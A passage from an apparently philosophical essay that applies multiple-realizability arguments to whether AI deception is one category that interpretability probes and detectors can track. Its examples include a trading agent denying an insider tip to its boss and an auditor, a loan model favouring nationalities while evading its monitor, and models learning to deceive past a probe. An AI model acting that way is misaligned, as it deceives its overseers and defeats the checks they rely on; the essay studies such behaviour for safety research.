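Fodor said his opponents assumed that things of different physical kinds can have no projectible description in common. This is close to premise 2, with physical kinds in place of mechanisms. Fodor saw no reason to believe the assumption, because any two things share countless properties, however much they differ physically, and some of those properties may figure in laws. He expected psychology to resemble economics in this respect, because quite different neural structures might serve the same psychological function.

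His account also explains why laws outside physics have exceptions. Each physical realizer of S₁ leads to some realizer of S₂ through its own physical process, and where one of these processes fails, the higher-level law fails too. A generalisation about deceptive models could have such exceptions. For example, models that lie might usually keep their story consistent, but fail to do so when a conversation is so long that they can no longer read the original lie. A researcher would attribute the lapse to the limit on how much text the model can read, and keep the generalisation.

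Fodor did not think his argument was conclusive. He thought it was an empirical question whether the kinds of one science match those of another, and he admitted that he explained natural kinds by laws and laws by natural kinds. He gives good reason to think that a physically mixed category can be projectible, but we would need evidence about deception to show that it is such a category.

The money example may also be weaker than it seems, because the people who spend bad coins and hoard good ones have similar psychologies, which plausibly explains why the law holds for coins of any metal. A defender of premise 2 could say that there is a shared mechanism, but it is in the people rather than the money. Deception might be similar. Which falsehoods work depends on the people who hear them, so models with very different internals might use the same tactics. That would help people predict a new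 model's tactics, but would give them no reason to expect particular activations inside it.

### The witness who dials 9, 1 and then 1

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case that the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used to show what scientists lose if they work only at the lower level. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a phone booth and dials a 9 and then a 1. Almost anyone can predict that the next digit will be another 1. The prediction depends on what the pedestrian saw, knows and intends, since 911 is the emergency number and people who see a bad accident usually want to call for help.

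A physiologist could trace how one way of seeing the crash and one way of having learned the number led to one sequence of muscle contractions. But people can learn the number from a parent or a poster, see or hear the crash, and dial with either hand. An unlimited number of physical events could fill each role, and many of them have nothing in common physiologically. Someone who considered only the physiology would miss the generalisation that covers all of them.

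Anyone who has the trading agent's weights can easily make the lower-level prediction by entering the boss's question and computing how likely the model is to give each possible reply. But this calculation doesn't show what a different model would do, or why this one would also deny to an auditor that it had received the tip. The explanation "It is trying to keep the boss from finding out" might cover all of these cases, if it is true.

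Patricia Churchland replied to Pylyshyn that the lower-level sciences build functional theories too. Neuroscientists might find a property that very different brains share at a level between single cells and whole thoughts. Interpretability researchers are looking for something like this when they describe a circuit by the steps it carries out rather than by its individual weights. If they found one description of this kind that covered every deceptive model, premise 3 would be false, and the category would not need Fodor's defence.

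### Several routes in one individual

Putnam compared species, but the philosopher Terence Horgan went further in 1993, suggesting that "multiple realizability might well begin at home". He wrote that, for all anyone knew, different neural states might realize the same belief or intention in a single person, even given the structure of that person's nervous system at a single moment. He emphasised that this was only a possibility.

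Carrie Figdor later pointed to some evidence that fits multiple realizability. In brain-imaging studies, the same task sometimes activates different areas in different people, or in one person on different attempts. Sceptics such as Kim and John Bickle had stressed that when one part of the brain takes over from a damaged part, the change follows a regular course. The person also usually performs worse than before, so it's unclear whether the new part has taken over quite the same function.

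The parallel for AI is a single model that deceives through several mechanisms. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it is a good match for Horgan's nervous system at a single moment. The trading agent might use one mechanism to deny the tip when its boss asks about it and another to leave the tip out of a written report. Merrill and Srivastava's patching experiments, in which the same few attention heads mattered in several situations, are evidence against an extreme version of this idea.

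Horgan's possibility threatens the compromise David Lewis had offered in reply to Putnam. Lewis pointed out that "the winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" can both be true if they are about different weeks. In the same way, pain might be one brain state in humans and another in molluscs. An interpretability researcher could similarly give up on a universal deception detector and build one for each model. But if one model deceives through several mechanisms, even a detector built for that model could miss some of them. Ned Block objected that if psychologists narrowed their categories until each matched a single neural kind, they would lose most of the generalisations that make psychology worth doing.

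### A role for deception

To apply this defence to deception, we need to say what the role is. Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a working paper from 2026, does so without assuming that AI models have beliefs and desires like those of humans. It defines generalized versions, "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", by what they do. Write B(p) for a state of an entity with the content p, and D(q) for another state with the content q. These are a g-belief and a g-desire if and only if they meet two conditions:

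1. B(p) and D(q) together function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true.
2. The entity could also combine D(q) with some different g-belief, or B(p) with some different g-desire, and each new pair functions to cause different behaviour from the original pair.

Here, a state has the function of causing some behaviour if it exists because causing that behaviour was useful in training or evolution, or because a designer intended it to do so. This definition allows g-beliefs to be false and g-desires to misfire.

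A thermostat meets both conditions. Suppose it measures 17°C and its target is 20°C. It turns the heating on, which tends to bring the room to 20°C if the room really is at 17°C. The heating goes off if the measurement changes to 22°C while the target stays the same, or if someone lowers the target to 15°C while the measurement stays at 17°C. So the thermostat has a g-belief and a g-desire, though only about temperature. A table has neither, because it cannot switch between behaviours. An animal's alarm call is not evidence of g-beliefs and g-desires if it always triggers flight, because the information that a predator is near and the push to flee then cannot vary separately.

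Thormann then defines strategic deception. An entity E strategically deceives another agent A if and only if:

1. E's behaviour causes A to g-believe something false, p, or stops A from coming to g-believe the truth.
2. E g-believes that p is false.
3. E g-desires that A g-believe p (or that A not g-believe the truth), E g-believes that the behaviour will bring this about, and these two states cause the behaviour in the way that they function to.

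A thermostat cannot do this, because it has no states that represent what anybody believes. A faulty one might well still mislead someone by displaying 20°C in a room at 17°C.

The trading agent might meet the definition, since its boss comes to believe falsely that there was no tip. The agent must also have a state that registers the tip, another that favours the boss not knowing about it, and a third that registers that a denial would keep the boss from knowing. The last two must produce the denial. The second condition on g-attitudes suggests varying what the agent registers and what it favours. If the agent learns that the boss has already seen the tip, a denial will no longer work, and the agent should do something else, such as make an excuse. If it favours the boss knowing, it should disclose the tip.

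The Alice model probably doesn't fill this role, because its trained response is more like the alarm call. Many mechanisms can fill one role, but of the Alice model and a scheming trading agent, only the agent would fill this one. A category that includes both would need a looser role or a different defence.

Thormann's definition also requires the deception to succeed, but Thormann allows for "attempted strategic deception" when everything but the success is in place.

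### Describing both sides at the same grain

So far the defence has assumed that different mechanisms fill the same role. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) suspected that this impression comes from describing minds coarsely and brains finely. An octopus and a human are both "hungry" if that only means seeking food. They differ in what they eat and in how and when they look for it, so a finer description would give them different psychological states as well as different brain states. A coarser description of the brain might instead give them the same brain state. Bechtel and Mundale argued that most supposed cases of multiple realization disappear if people describe minds and brains at the same level of detail.

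They supported this with the practice of neuroscientists. Korbinian Brodmann, who published a famous map of the cortex in 1909, compared 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave the same numbers to areas he thought corresponded. Later researchers studied vision in macaques to understand it in humans. Brain-imaging researchers average the activity of many people, and could hardly get clear results if each person's brain did the task in its own way.

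But Brodmann's animals were all mammals, and their brains are alike partly because they have common ancestors. Lawrence Shapiro, himself a critic of multiple realizability, pointed out that such comparisons are a poor test of it. A better test would be to look for different brains that produce similar abilities. Most current language models are more like a group of mammals than like a mammal and an octopus, because they have similar architectures and learned from much of the same text. So finding a mechanism they share would not show that every possible deceiver has it.

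The warning about grain applies to interpretability. "It misleads the user" is a coarse description of behaviour, while "head 5 in layer 12 writes to this direction" is a fine description of a mechanism. Two models will almost always differ at the fine level, even if they share a design and differ only in the random weights they started training from. That difference alone does not show that they deceive in different ways. A fair comparison might test whether both models represent what the user knows and use it to choose a reply.

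### Corkscrews and differences that matter

Shapiro proposed that two things count as different realizations of a kind only if they do its job in different ways. Two corkscrews of the same design, one steel and one aluminium, don't meet this test, because the metal makes no difference to how they remove a cork. A corkscrew that pulls the cork out with a single lever and one that pushes it out with compressed air are much better candidates.

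He then used the test to pose a dilemma for defenders of multiple realizability. If two realizers share most of their causally relevant properties, they are not really distinct realizations. If they share few, few laws will be true of both, and those will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice. Either way, there is no interesting science of one kind with many realizers.

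Shapiro and Thomas Polger developed the test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). As they restate it in The Brains Blog's *Bird Brains* (2017), A and B are multiple realizers of a kind only if:

1. One science or model classifies them as the same kind.
2. Another classifies them as different kinds.
3. The features that make the second science separate them are among those that make the first group them together.
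4. The relevant variation between them in the second science is distinct from the variation that the first already allows within the kind.

The metal of the corkscrews fails condition 3 because it isn't part of what makes them corkscrews. Condition 4 excludes cases like two watches of the same design, one of which runs slow, because both keep time in the same way.

Rewired ferrets, an apparent case of one function in two structures, show how demanding the standard for multiple realization is. Experimenters redirected the ferrets' visual nerves to the part of the brain that normally processes sound, and the animals could still see. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, however, they saw much less well than normal ferrets, and their auditory cortex developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. Polger and Shapiro concluded that the two areas don't process vision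 in relevantly different ways and that the remaining differences are variation within one kind, according to the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's review of *The Multiple Realization Book*.

Defenders have replied with other cases. Ken Aizawa described realization by "compensatory differences", in which a change to one property offsets a change to another, leaving the result exactly the same. A narrow pipe at high pressure, for example, can deliver water at the same rate as a wide pipe at low pressure. Shapiro could answer that these are two settings of one mechanism. In *The functional unity of special science kinds*, Weiskopf (2020) compares early vision across species. He argues that diverse physical mechanisms do converge on the same functional properties, and that this doesn't depend on describing the properties too coarsely.

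The test rules out many easy examples for deception. Running the trading agent on different chips or moving the same computation to different attention heads changes nothing about how it deceives. A real case would need two models that fit their falsehoods to the listener in different ways. One might keep a running record of what the boss knows and write a reply consistent with it. Another might draft several replies, predict the boss's reaction to each and send the one that works best. These models would differ in how they work out a reply's effect on the boss's beliefs, and working that out is part of what makes them deceivers. Nobody has yet shown that actual models differ in this way.

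Shapiro's worry about dull laws is harder to answer. "Strategic deceivers respond to what their listeners believe" is nearly true by definition, like the law about mousetraps. The category needs more informative generalisations. Thormann argues, for example, that systems with this capacity are more likely to succeed in deceiving people than systems that only act on reflex or produce falsehoods unsystematically. Another candidate is that a model that hides a tip from its boss will also tend to hide it from an auditor or tamper with the records. These claims could be false, so they would be worth having if they held across models with different mechanisms.

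### When one network has thousands of explanations

All of these tests assume that researchers can tell which mechanism a system uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this assumption on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They trained one, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, including:

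(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

These always give the same answer, but go through different intermediate results. Which of the possible algorithms does the network use?

The researchers tried two common strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed, then asked which logical step each unit could be carrying out. They found 85 perfect circuits, averaging about 536 consistent interpretations each. In the second, they started from a candidate algorithm and searched for groups of units that matched its intermediate results. A match was perfect if changing the units always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. They tested only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

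Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on more logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, but didn't remove the problem. A bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

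Multiple realization, in Fodor's sense, is about different systems, or one system on different occasions, filling a role in different ways. Méloux and colleagues found many descriptions of one network doing one task, all of which pass the same tests, so it would be a mistake to treat these thousands of descriptions as separate realizers. Also, a circuit that could compute XOR by itself is not necessarily what produces the answer when the whole network runs.

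The result does undermine simple ways of counting mechanisms. If one team finds circuit X behind a lie in one model, and another team finds circuit Y behind a lie in a second model, they might conclude that the models deceive differently. But each model might also contain a circuit like the other's that nobody looked for. Finding the same algorithm in both would also be inconclusive, because a different algorithm might fit each of them equally well. So the difficulty affects premise 3, which denies a shared mechanism, as much as it affects the claim that one role has many realizers.

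It is unknown how far this carries over to language models. The networks in these experiments were tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not arise in larger models trained on complex data, though they think anyone who claims this needs to show why. They also discuss the pragmatic response that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the system. For deception, this suggests comparing mechanisms by what happens when researchers intervene on them. If the same kind of change stops two models from deceiving without changing their honest answers, that is better evidence of a common mechanism than similar circuit diagrams.

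### Testing a mechanism against the role

Studying a mechanism can help us understand a functional kind even when other mechanisms could fill the same role. Some philosophers thought multiple realizability meant that psychologists could ignore the brain. By the same reasoning, interpretability would be irrelevant to deception if deception is a functional kind. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, use chess to explain the mistake. People can play it with wooden pieces, on a screen or with coconuts in the sand, so no physical property makes something a pawn. Someone who already knows the rules learns nothing about strategy from the shape of the pieces. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching could learn a lot from seeing that all the pieces in the front row look the same, since this suggests that they move in the same way. That clue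 is useful even though a game played with coconuts might not provide it.

Interpretability researchers can use a role definition to work out what a candidate mechanism has to do. For deception, Thormann suggests looking for a model's internal representation of another agent coming to hold a false belief, checking that it is active at the end of a deceptive answer, and disrupting it to see whether the model gets worse at deceiving. Earlier work makes this look feasible. Zhu and colleagues gave language models stories in which a character forms a belief, and trained probes that could read from the activations what the character believed and whether the belief was true. Yang and colleagues found that when they told models to lie, the activations for true and false statements swapped places in the late layers, and that substituting activations from honest runs restored honest answers. Thormann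 notes that neither result shows that a model chooses its words for their effect on a listener's beliefs.

For the trading agent, a researcher could keep the tip and the boss's question the same and vary only whether the boss has already seen the tip. If a candidate state represents the boss's ignorance, it should change when the boss's knowledge changes. Setting the state by hand to "the boss already knows" should make the agent drop its denial without affecting its answers to unrelated questions. A probe that had only learned to recognise role-play would probably fail this test, even with a high AUC.

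If a state passes the test, the researcher has found one realizer of the role. The role definition gives no reason to expect the same direction or circuit in another model, or even in the same model when it deceives by omission. If the state recurs, that will be a further fact about how these models are built and trained. If it doesn't, the researcher can keep the category and apply the same test to the next candidate, but will need a different detector.

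## Jade and the objection that a mixed category supports no predictions

Putnam and Fodor thought that pain could be a good scientific category even if very different physical states fill its role. Jaegwon Kim accepted that different states might fill the role but drew the opposite conclusion (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Mind and Multiple Realizability*). In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), he argued that if they do, findings about some pains give us no reason to expect the same of others. If he is right, the appeal to roles does not refute premise 2 of the argument against deception, which holds that a category is projectible only if its members share a relevant mechanism.

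### Green jade

Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures, though people once took it to be one. Kim asks how this affects the generalisation "jade is green". Suppose people have examined millions of samples of jade and found them all green, and someone then discovers from the records that every sample was jadeite. The records still strongly support "jadeite is green", but they contain no evidence about nephrite. Since "jade is green" is true only if both minerals are green, half of it is untested.

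According to Kim, jade is a disjunctive kind, "jadeite or nephrite", and the two minerals have too little in common for samples of one to support predictions about the other. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block 1996) shows what would go wrong if such categories were projectible. Suppose that ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. They all also belong to the category "has arthritis or lupus". If this evidence confirmed that ibuprofen helps everyone in that category, it would confirm that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, even though the data contain no information about lupus.

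One objection is that anyone can split a good category in the same way. Every emerald is either African or non-African, so "emeralds are green" also combines two generalisations. Kim replies that using "or" is not a problem in itself. We believe African and non-African emeralds are similar in the ways that matter to their colour, whereas jadeite and nephrite lack the similarities that matter. For minerals, these are mostly similarities in microstructure, because microstructure explains so many of a mineral's other properties.

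Researchers need background knowledge to tell whether a category is more like jade or more like emeralds. A set of transcripts labelled "deceptive" could be either, because a researcher can't tell from the label whether the same mechanism inside the models produced them all.

### From jade to pain

Kim then supposes that pain has three realizers: one neural state in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. Functionalists say that to be in pain is to have some state that fills the pain role. If only these three states fill it, Kim argues, then being in pain is the same as being in the human, reptilian or Martian state. Fodor had said that such a mixed list has no place in a scientific law. Kim asks why pain should have a place in one if the list it is equivalent to does not.

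His example of a possible law is that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Suppose psychologists have confirmed this many times in humans. It holds because of how human brains are wired. Martians have different wiring, so the human results are no reason to expect the law to hold for them.

Block offers another comparison, which is closer to deception than jade is because the category is defined by an effect. A substance is "dormitive" if some property of it puts people to sleep. Secobarbital and diazepam are both dormitive, but they are chemically different and work in different ways. If a laboratory found that every dormitive substance it tested caused cancer, but all of them were secobarbital, Kim would say that the tests provide no evidence about diazepam. "Causes false beliefs" is the same sort of description as "causes sleep", and the things that fit either description need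 not have anything else in common.

Kim also has a more direct argument, which depends on two principles about causes. He calls them the Causal Individuation of Kinds and the Causal Inheritance Principle, and they are the first two steps here:

1. Scientific kinds group things by their causal powers, meaning what they can bring about.
2. When a physical state realizes a mental state in some system, that instance of the mental state has exactly the causal powers of the physical state.
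3. The different realizers of a mental state have different causal powers.
4. So instances of the mental state that have different realizers belong to different scientific kinds.

The inheritance principle is hard for a physicalist to deny. If a pain could do more than the brain state that realizes it, nothing at the lower level would explain the extra power. Likewise, if the trading agent, a language model, has a plan to hide the tip from its boss, the plan can affect the agent's reply only through the activations and weights that realize it.

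Block presents the result as a dilemma. Pain and the long list of its realizers always occur together as a matter of natural law, so either both are kinds or neither is. If both are, scientists can reduce pain to the list, and Fodor's argument against reduction fails. If neither is, there is no science of pain as such. Safety researchers could accept a category that reduces to a list of mechanisms if it still supported predictions. They should worry about the possibility that neither the category nor the list supports any.

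### One reduction for each type of structure

Kim did not conclude that psychology is a pseudo-science like alchemy. He proposed that scientists explain mental states separately for each type of physical structure, which he called local reduction. A local reduction needs a bridge law of this form:

If a system has structure S, then it is in mental state M if and only if it is in physical state P.

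P would be the human pain state in humans and the reptilian pain state in reptiles. Psychology could succeed for each species, but a psychology of all species would only be a collection of separate theories. Kim accepted the use of such a collection if people were "careful, above all," with their inductions. He also thought that pains exist, as tables and jade do, and that the concept of pain is useful. But there are no laws about tables as such, and there might be none about pains.

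One objection is that even a species may be too broad a category, since brains differ between people and change within one person. Kim replied that neuroscientists would be unlikely to look for the neural basis of pain in humans unless they had reason to think that human brains were very similar. If brains varied greatly, each person's psychology would still depend on that person's neurobiology, though working out how might not be worthwhile.

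In AI, the equivalent of a species could be a family of models, a single model, or a model at one stage of its training. If every new training run produced a new mechanism for deception, a developer would have to start again each time. Kim also allows for the possibility, raised by Horgan, that one system could realize a state in several ways. The P in that system's bridge law is then a list of different realizations, and the jade problem arises again within a single network.

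### What a mixed test set hides

A numerical example illustrates Kim's warning about inductions. Suppose that deceptive replies come from two mechanisms, A and B, and that a detector catches 95% of the replies from A and 50% of those from B. Its developers test it on 1,000 deceptive replies, 900 from A and 100 from B. The detector catches 855 of the replies from A and 50 of those from B, so the developers report a catch rate of 90.5%.

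In use, the two types turn out to be equally common. Out of 1,000 deceptive replies, the detector now catches 475 of type A and 250 of type B, or 72.5% in all. The share it misses has nearly tripled, from 9.5% to 27.5%, though the detector works exactly as it did before. If a is the share of deceptive replies that are type A, the calculation is:

catch rate = 0.95a + 0.50(1 − a)

What would the developers have needed to know to predict the 72.5%? The mix in use would not have been enough by itself, because many pairs of catch rates are consistent with the 90.5% in the tests:

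| Catch rate on type A | Catch rate on type B | Rate in the tests (90% type A) | Rate in use (50% type A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 90.5% | 52.5% |
| 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 72.5% |
| 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 89.4% | 100% | 90.5% | 94.7% |

The developers need to know both the mix and the separate rates for A and B, since the separate rates alone allow an overall catch rate anywhere from 50% to 95%. If they cannot label individual replies, they could still work out the separate rates from two test sets whose mixes they know. For example, suppose the detector catches 77% of a second set in which 60% of the replies are type A. The share of type A is 30 percentage points lower than in the original tests and the catch rate is 13.5 points lower, so going from all type A to all type B would lower the catch rate by 45 points. That gives 95% for A and 50% for B.

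Estimating the rate for B also requires enough cases. A test set of 100 replies with the original mix contains only ten of type B. If the detector's true catch rate for type B is 50%, it will catch three or fewer of the ten, or seven or more, about a third of the time.

This repair fails if a mechanism that was absent from the tests appears in deployment. Suppose A and B each account for 40% of deceptive replies in deployment, and an unknown type C accounts for the other 20%. The type A and B replies that the detector catches make up 58% of all deceptive replies. Its overall catch rate could therefore be anywhere from 58% to 78%, depending on how many of the type C replies it catches.

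A detector that works better on long transcripts than on short ones would have the same problem if the mix of lengths changed, so the arithmetic does not depend on A and B being different mechanisms. Kim makes the stronger claim that a catch rate of 95% on A is no evidence about B unless the two are relevantly similar. The problem is also harder to fix for mechanisms than for lengths, because anyone can sort transcripts by length, but sorting them by mechanism requires an understanding that interpretability researchers are still trying to get. Developers who sorted by topic instead might end up with both A and B in every group.

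### Whether a role is more than a list

Fodor answered Kim in 1997 by arguing that pain is not like jade. As Block reports the argument, the list of jade's realizers is closed. Only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, so glass treated to look and behave like jade would still not be jade. The list of pain's realizers is open. A creature with a silicon brain could be in pain even if none ever has been, and its state would count as pain because of what the state did.

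Block is not persuaded. He thinks that if geologists found a new stone with all of jade's surface properties, people might well call it a third type of jade. More importantly, an open list of realizers makes Kim's problem worse. If we can learn nothing about nephrite from samples of jadeite, we are unlikely to learn much from samples of today's realizers about those that don't yet exist.

Block is right about this for a deception detector, because developers cannot sample a mechanism that a future training method will create. An open category does have one advantage, since researchers can recognise new members by their role, even ones of a completely new design. But recognising a new member doesn't tell them what else will be true of it.

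Fodor's other reply was that successful sciences outside physics already exist, and that they contain reliable large-scale regularities even though the mechanisms behind them often vary physically. He admitted that he could not explain how this is possible, and asked "why is there anything except physics?" *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (Loewer 2009) separates two views that defenders of these sciences tend to conflate. On the modest view, the laws of physics determine which regularities there are, and other scientists describe the ones that interest them in their own vocabulary. On the ambitious view, these sciences have laws over and above those of physics. Loewer thinks that Fodor was committed to the ambitious view and that it is very implausible.

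Defending deception as a category requires only the modest view. As Loewer points out, a biologist can have evidence that Mendel's laws hold without knowing how physics makes them hold. Similarly, if researchers found that, across many different designs, models that lied to their users also tended to alter their logs, they would have reason to expect the same of the next model that lied, whether or not they knew the mechanisms. A thousand runs of a single model would be much weaker evidence, just as a thousand samples of jadeite would be weak evidence about jade in general.

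Neither of Fodor's replies explains why models with different mechanisms would agree in this way. Without an explanation, it is hard to say how far the pattern should extend beyond the models already studied.

### Sharing some causal powers but not all

A different reply, from McClamrock's *Emergence Unscathed* (1993), is that Kim's direct argument contains a mistake. McClamrock accepts for the sake of argument that each instance of a mental state has exactly the powers of its realizer. A complete description of those powers would then put instances with different realizers into different groups, but not every scientific classification has to do so, because scientists rarely classify things by all of their causal powers. Astronomers who study orbits group bodies by mass, position and motion, and ignore what they are made of and whether anything lives on them. This is a more abstract description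 of the powers planets already have, and it doesn't credit them with any mysterious extra ones.

McClamrock's best example is a variable in a computer program. While the program runs, the variable's value changes, and the computer may move it to a different memory location, store it on disk or compress it. These physical states typically share no feature that distinguishes them from the states of other variables. They are states of one variable because of their role in the program. Conversely, the same machine operation can record a carried digit in one context and add a letter to a line of text in another.

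Both halves of the example apply to probes. Someone who monitored a single memory address would lose track of the variable when the computer moved it, even though the variable is a good category for explaining what the program does. A probe that reads one direction at one layer could miss deception in the same way. And a state that contributes to deception in one context might do something harmless in another. Pandey, for example, found attention heads that contribute both to judging facts honestly and to giving in to users.

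McClamrock concedes that Kim may be right about jade, but calls it a "degenerate case" that lacks the complexity of the kinds found in successful sciences. This reply is fair, and it shows that step 4 of Kim's argument does not follow. But it leaves open whether deception is more like jade or more like a program variable. Programmers can rely on a variable because other software keeps track of it wherever it is stored, but nobody has built anything comparable to keep a deceptive role intact across different models.

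Lenny Clapp defended a related view in 2001, arguing that a disjunctive property can be genuine if its members have causal powers in common. *The Subset View of Realization*, which sets out five problems for this family of views, lists Clapp among its defenders, along with Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson. On the subset view, a physical property realizes a mental property when the mental property's causal powers are some of the physical property's powers. For example, suppose that two realizers have these powers:

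realizer 1: {p, q, r, s}

realizer 2: {p, q, t, u}

A mental property with the powers {p, q} could have both as realizers. Findings about p and q in one realizer also apply to the other, but findings about r do not.

Of the two imagined deceivers, one keeps a running record of what the boss knows, and the other drafts several replies and picks one. Both can change their story when the boss learns something new, but only the first has a stored record that a probe could read before the agent starts writing. On Clapp's view, it would be reasonable to project the change of story from one agent to the other, but not the stored record.

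The subset view faces Shapiro's worry about dull laws. The powers that deceptive agents share might be only those that the definition of deception already requires, and the view gives no reason to expect them to share any others.

### What selection and design hold constant

Block does give a reason, which he calls the Disney Principle: the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that does a given job. Teacups think and talk in cartoons, but a real thinker needs more structure than a teacup has. Two things that do the same demanding job are therefore likely to be alike in other respects too.

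Natural selection, learning and deliberate design also push different systems towards the same result. Teachers get children to understand fractions in many different ways. Pens work on different principles and contain different materials, but they are all designed not to dissolve in their own ink. Block thinks these forces by themselves usually produce shallow similarities, and he doubts there are any deep scientific laws about pens. Deeper similarities appear when the job is hard and there are few ways to do it. Any eye, whatever its evolutionary history, has to bring light to a sensitive surface without destroying the information the light carries, so part of the eye must be transparent.

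Block therefore divides the properties of mental states into "D properties", which come from selection, learning or design working within nature's limits, and "realization properties", which come from the peculiarities of a particular realizer.

Block's main example of a D property comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. An animal that likes a new fruit will probably try others that resemble it. Shepard found that the probability of generalising in this way falls roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between the two things, in cases as different as colour perception in pigeons and the perception of Morse code in people. He also showed that a good engineer would build the same curve into a creature, given some simple assumptions about its needs and environment. Block would expect the next evolved creature to show this curve, and would expect it even in an all-purpose artificial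 creature.

His example of a realization property comes from American airmen in the Second World War. When some of them flew in unpressurised planes, their sinuses expanded and they felt pain again from old dental work done without a local anaesthetic. Natural selection is very unlikely to have favoured this, so there is little reason to expect it in a creature whose pains have a different physical basis.

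Block concludes that being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on what someone wants to predict. Pain could be a good category for predicting D properties but a poor one for predicting realization properties. Even jade supports predictions slightly better than Kim thought. Jadeite and nephrite both count as jade partly because of how they look, and a stone can have that look in only a limited number of ways. A million green samples of jadeite are therefore some reason, though not a strong one, to expect the first sample of nephrite to be green.

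This is the best answer to Kim of those considered here, because it explains when a mixed category will support predictions and when it won't. But Block thinks Kim is probably right that there is no science of all possible perceivers, and he doesn't know how strong nature's limits are. He also warns against guessing what evolution has favoured. For example, someone running from a bear on a sprained ankle would do better to ignore the ankle, so it isn't obvious that pain should seize an animal's attention.

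### The same reasoning for trained models

Block was writing about evolved creatures, and extending his argument to the training of language models goes beyond what he claims. But the extension is natural, because training also selects by results.

The loan model earned reward for favouring certain nationalities without alerting its monitor. Researchers could train ten copies of it from different random starting weights. Training would change a copy's weights whenever its summaries set off the monitor or failed to get the favoured applicants their loans. If training succeeded, all ten copies should end up writing harsher summaries of the disfavoured applicants without naming their nationality. The reward does not depend on how a copy does this. One copy might represent what the monitor looks for, while another might only link some nationalities with harsh adjectives.

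Someone who had studied nine of the copies could predict quite confidently what the tenth would write, but would know much less about where to find the cause in its activations. In Block's terms, the harsh summaries are a D property and the location of the cause is a realization property. The category would then be projectible for outcomes but not for the internal signatures that a probe needs.

But training only makes the copies agree in the situations it covers. Suppose the researchers later make the monitor also penalise harsh adjectives. A copy with a plan might find another way to favour the same applicants, while a copy with a reflex would keep writing harshly and set off the monitor. The original training didn't cover this situation, so even the copies' outcomes might diverge.

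The inference is also weaker for the trading agent. Training made the Alice model give Alice wrong answers, so other models trained in the same way should do so too. Nobody trained the trading agent specifically to deny having a tip. Its denial may be a by-product (biologists would call it a spandrel) of training for other things, such as playing a role convincingly or getting good results. Selection alone gives us less reason to expect a by-product to recur in the next model.

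Internal signatures might still carry over to some extent. The Disney Principle applies to adaptations and by-products alike, and depends only on how many ways there are to produce a trait. If nearly every way of tailoring a lie requires a representation of what the listener knows, most strategic deceivers will have one. The similar designs and training texts of current models narrow the options further. This would fit the partly overlapping signatures that researchers have found within single models, but researchers still couldn't infer from this which direction or layer carries the representation in a new model.

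Developers could also change what training selects for by penalising a model whenever a probe classifies its activations as deceptive. The model might become more honest, or it might come to deceive by a mechanism that the probe doesn't detect. Either change would avoid the penalty, so the probe's good record on earlier models would no longer be a reason to trust it on this one.

Researchers could test much of this by training the ten copies. They would first look for the state that causes the harsh summaries in one copy, by changing its activations and watching the output, and then look for states with the same effect in the others. If the summaries matched closely but the states causing them did not, that would support the extension of Block's argument. If the states matched too, premise 3 would be false for these models, and one detector might be enough.

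### One general detector or several local ones

Kim's remedy suggests building a separate detector for each mechanism. In the earlier example, two local detectors that each caught 95% of their own type would together catch at least 95% of the total, whatever the mix of A and B. The 16 probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained do not quite fit this approach, because the researchers sorted deception by descriptions such as "bluff" and "white lie" rather than by mechanism. Two bluffs might have different mechanisms, and a bluff and a white lie might share one.

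Using more local detectors also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, and their mistakes are independent, two together flag about 2% and 16 flag about 15%. To bring the total for 16 down to 1%, a developer would have to set each to flag only about 0.06% of honest replies, and each would then miss more deception.

The case for a general detector depends on how much deception comes from mechanisms that nobody has identified. Suppose the general detector catches half of that deception and the two local detectors catch none. If the rest is an even mix of A and B, the general detector catches 72.5% of it and the local ones catch 95%. The general detector then catches more deception overall only if unidentified mechanisms cause more than about 31% of all deception.

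But the assumption that the general detector catches half of the unknown types is the sort of prediction that Kim distrusts. A developer can partly test this assumption by training the detector without any examples of type B and then running it on type B. If it does no better than chance, the developer has little reason to rely on it for type C. If it does well, that is some evidence that A and B have something in common, which C may or may not share.

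A developer can also guard against type C by checking outcomes directly. An auditor who compares the messages the trading agent received with what it told its boss will find a false denial, whatever mechanism produced it. This check requires independent records and works only after the agent has made the denial.

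## Gliders and the idea that a pattern can be real without a mechanism of its own

Kim aimed his objection at functional roles, which need some internal state to fill them. The other main defence of deception as a category drops that requirement. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that beliefs and desires are patterns people find in one another's behaviour, and that these patterns can be real even if no separate item in the brain corresponds to each belief. On this view, "the trading agent is trying to hide the tip" can be true because it describes a regularity in the agent's behaviour, whatever produces that regularity. If the same regularity held for models with quite different mechanisms, premise 2 would be false.

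People also see faces in clouds and fortunes in the stars, so Dennett needed a way to tell real patterns from imagined ones. He developed it using two examples much simpler than minds.

### An object that the rules never mention

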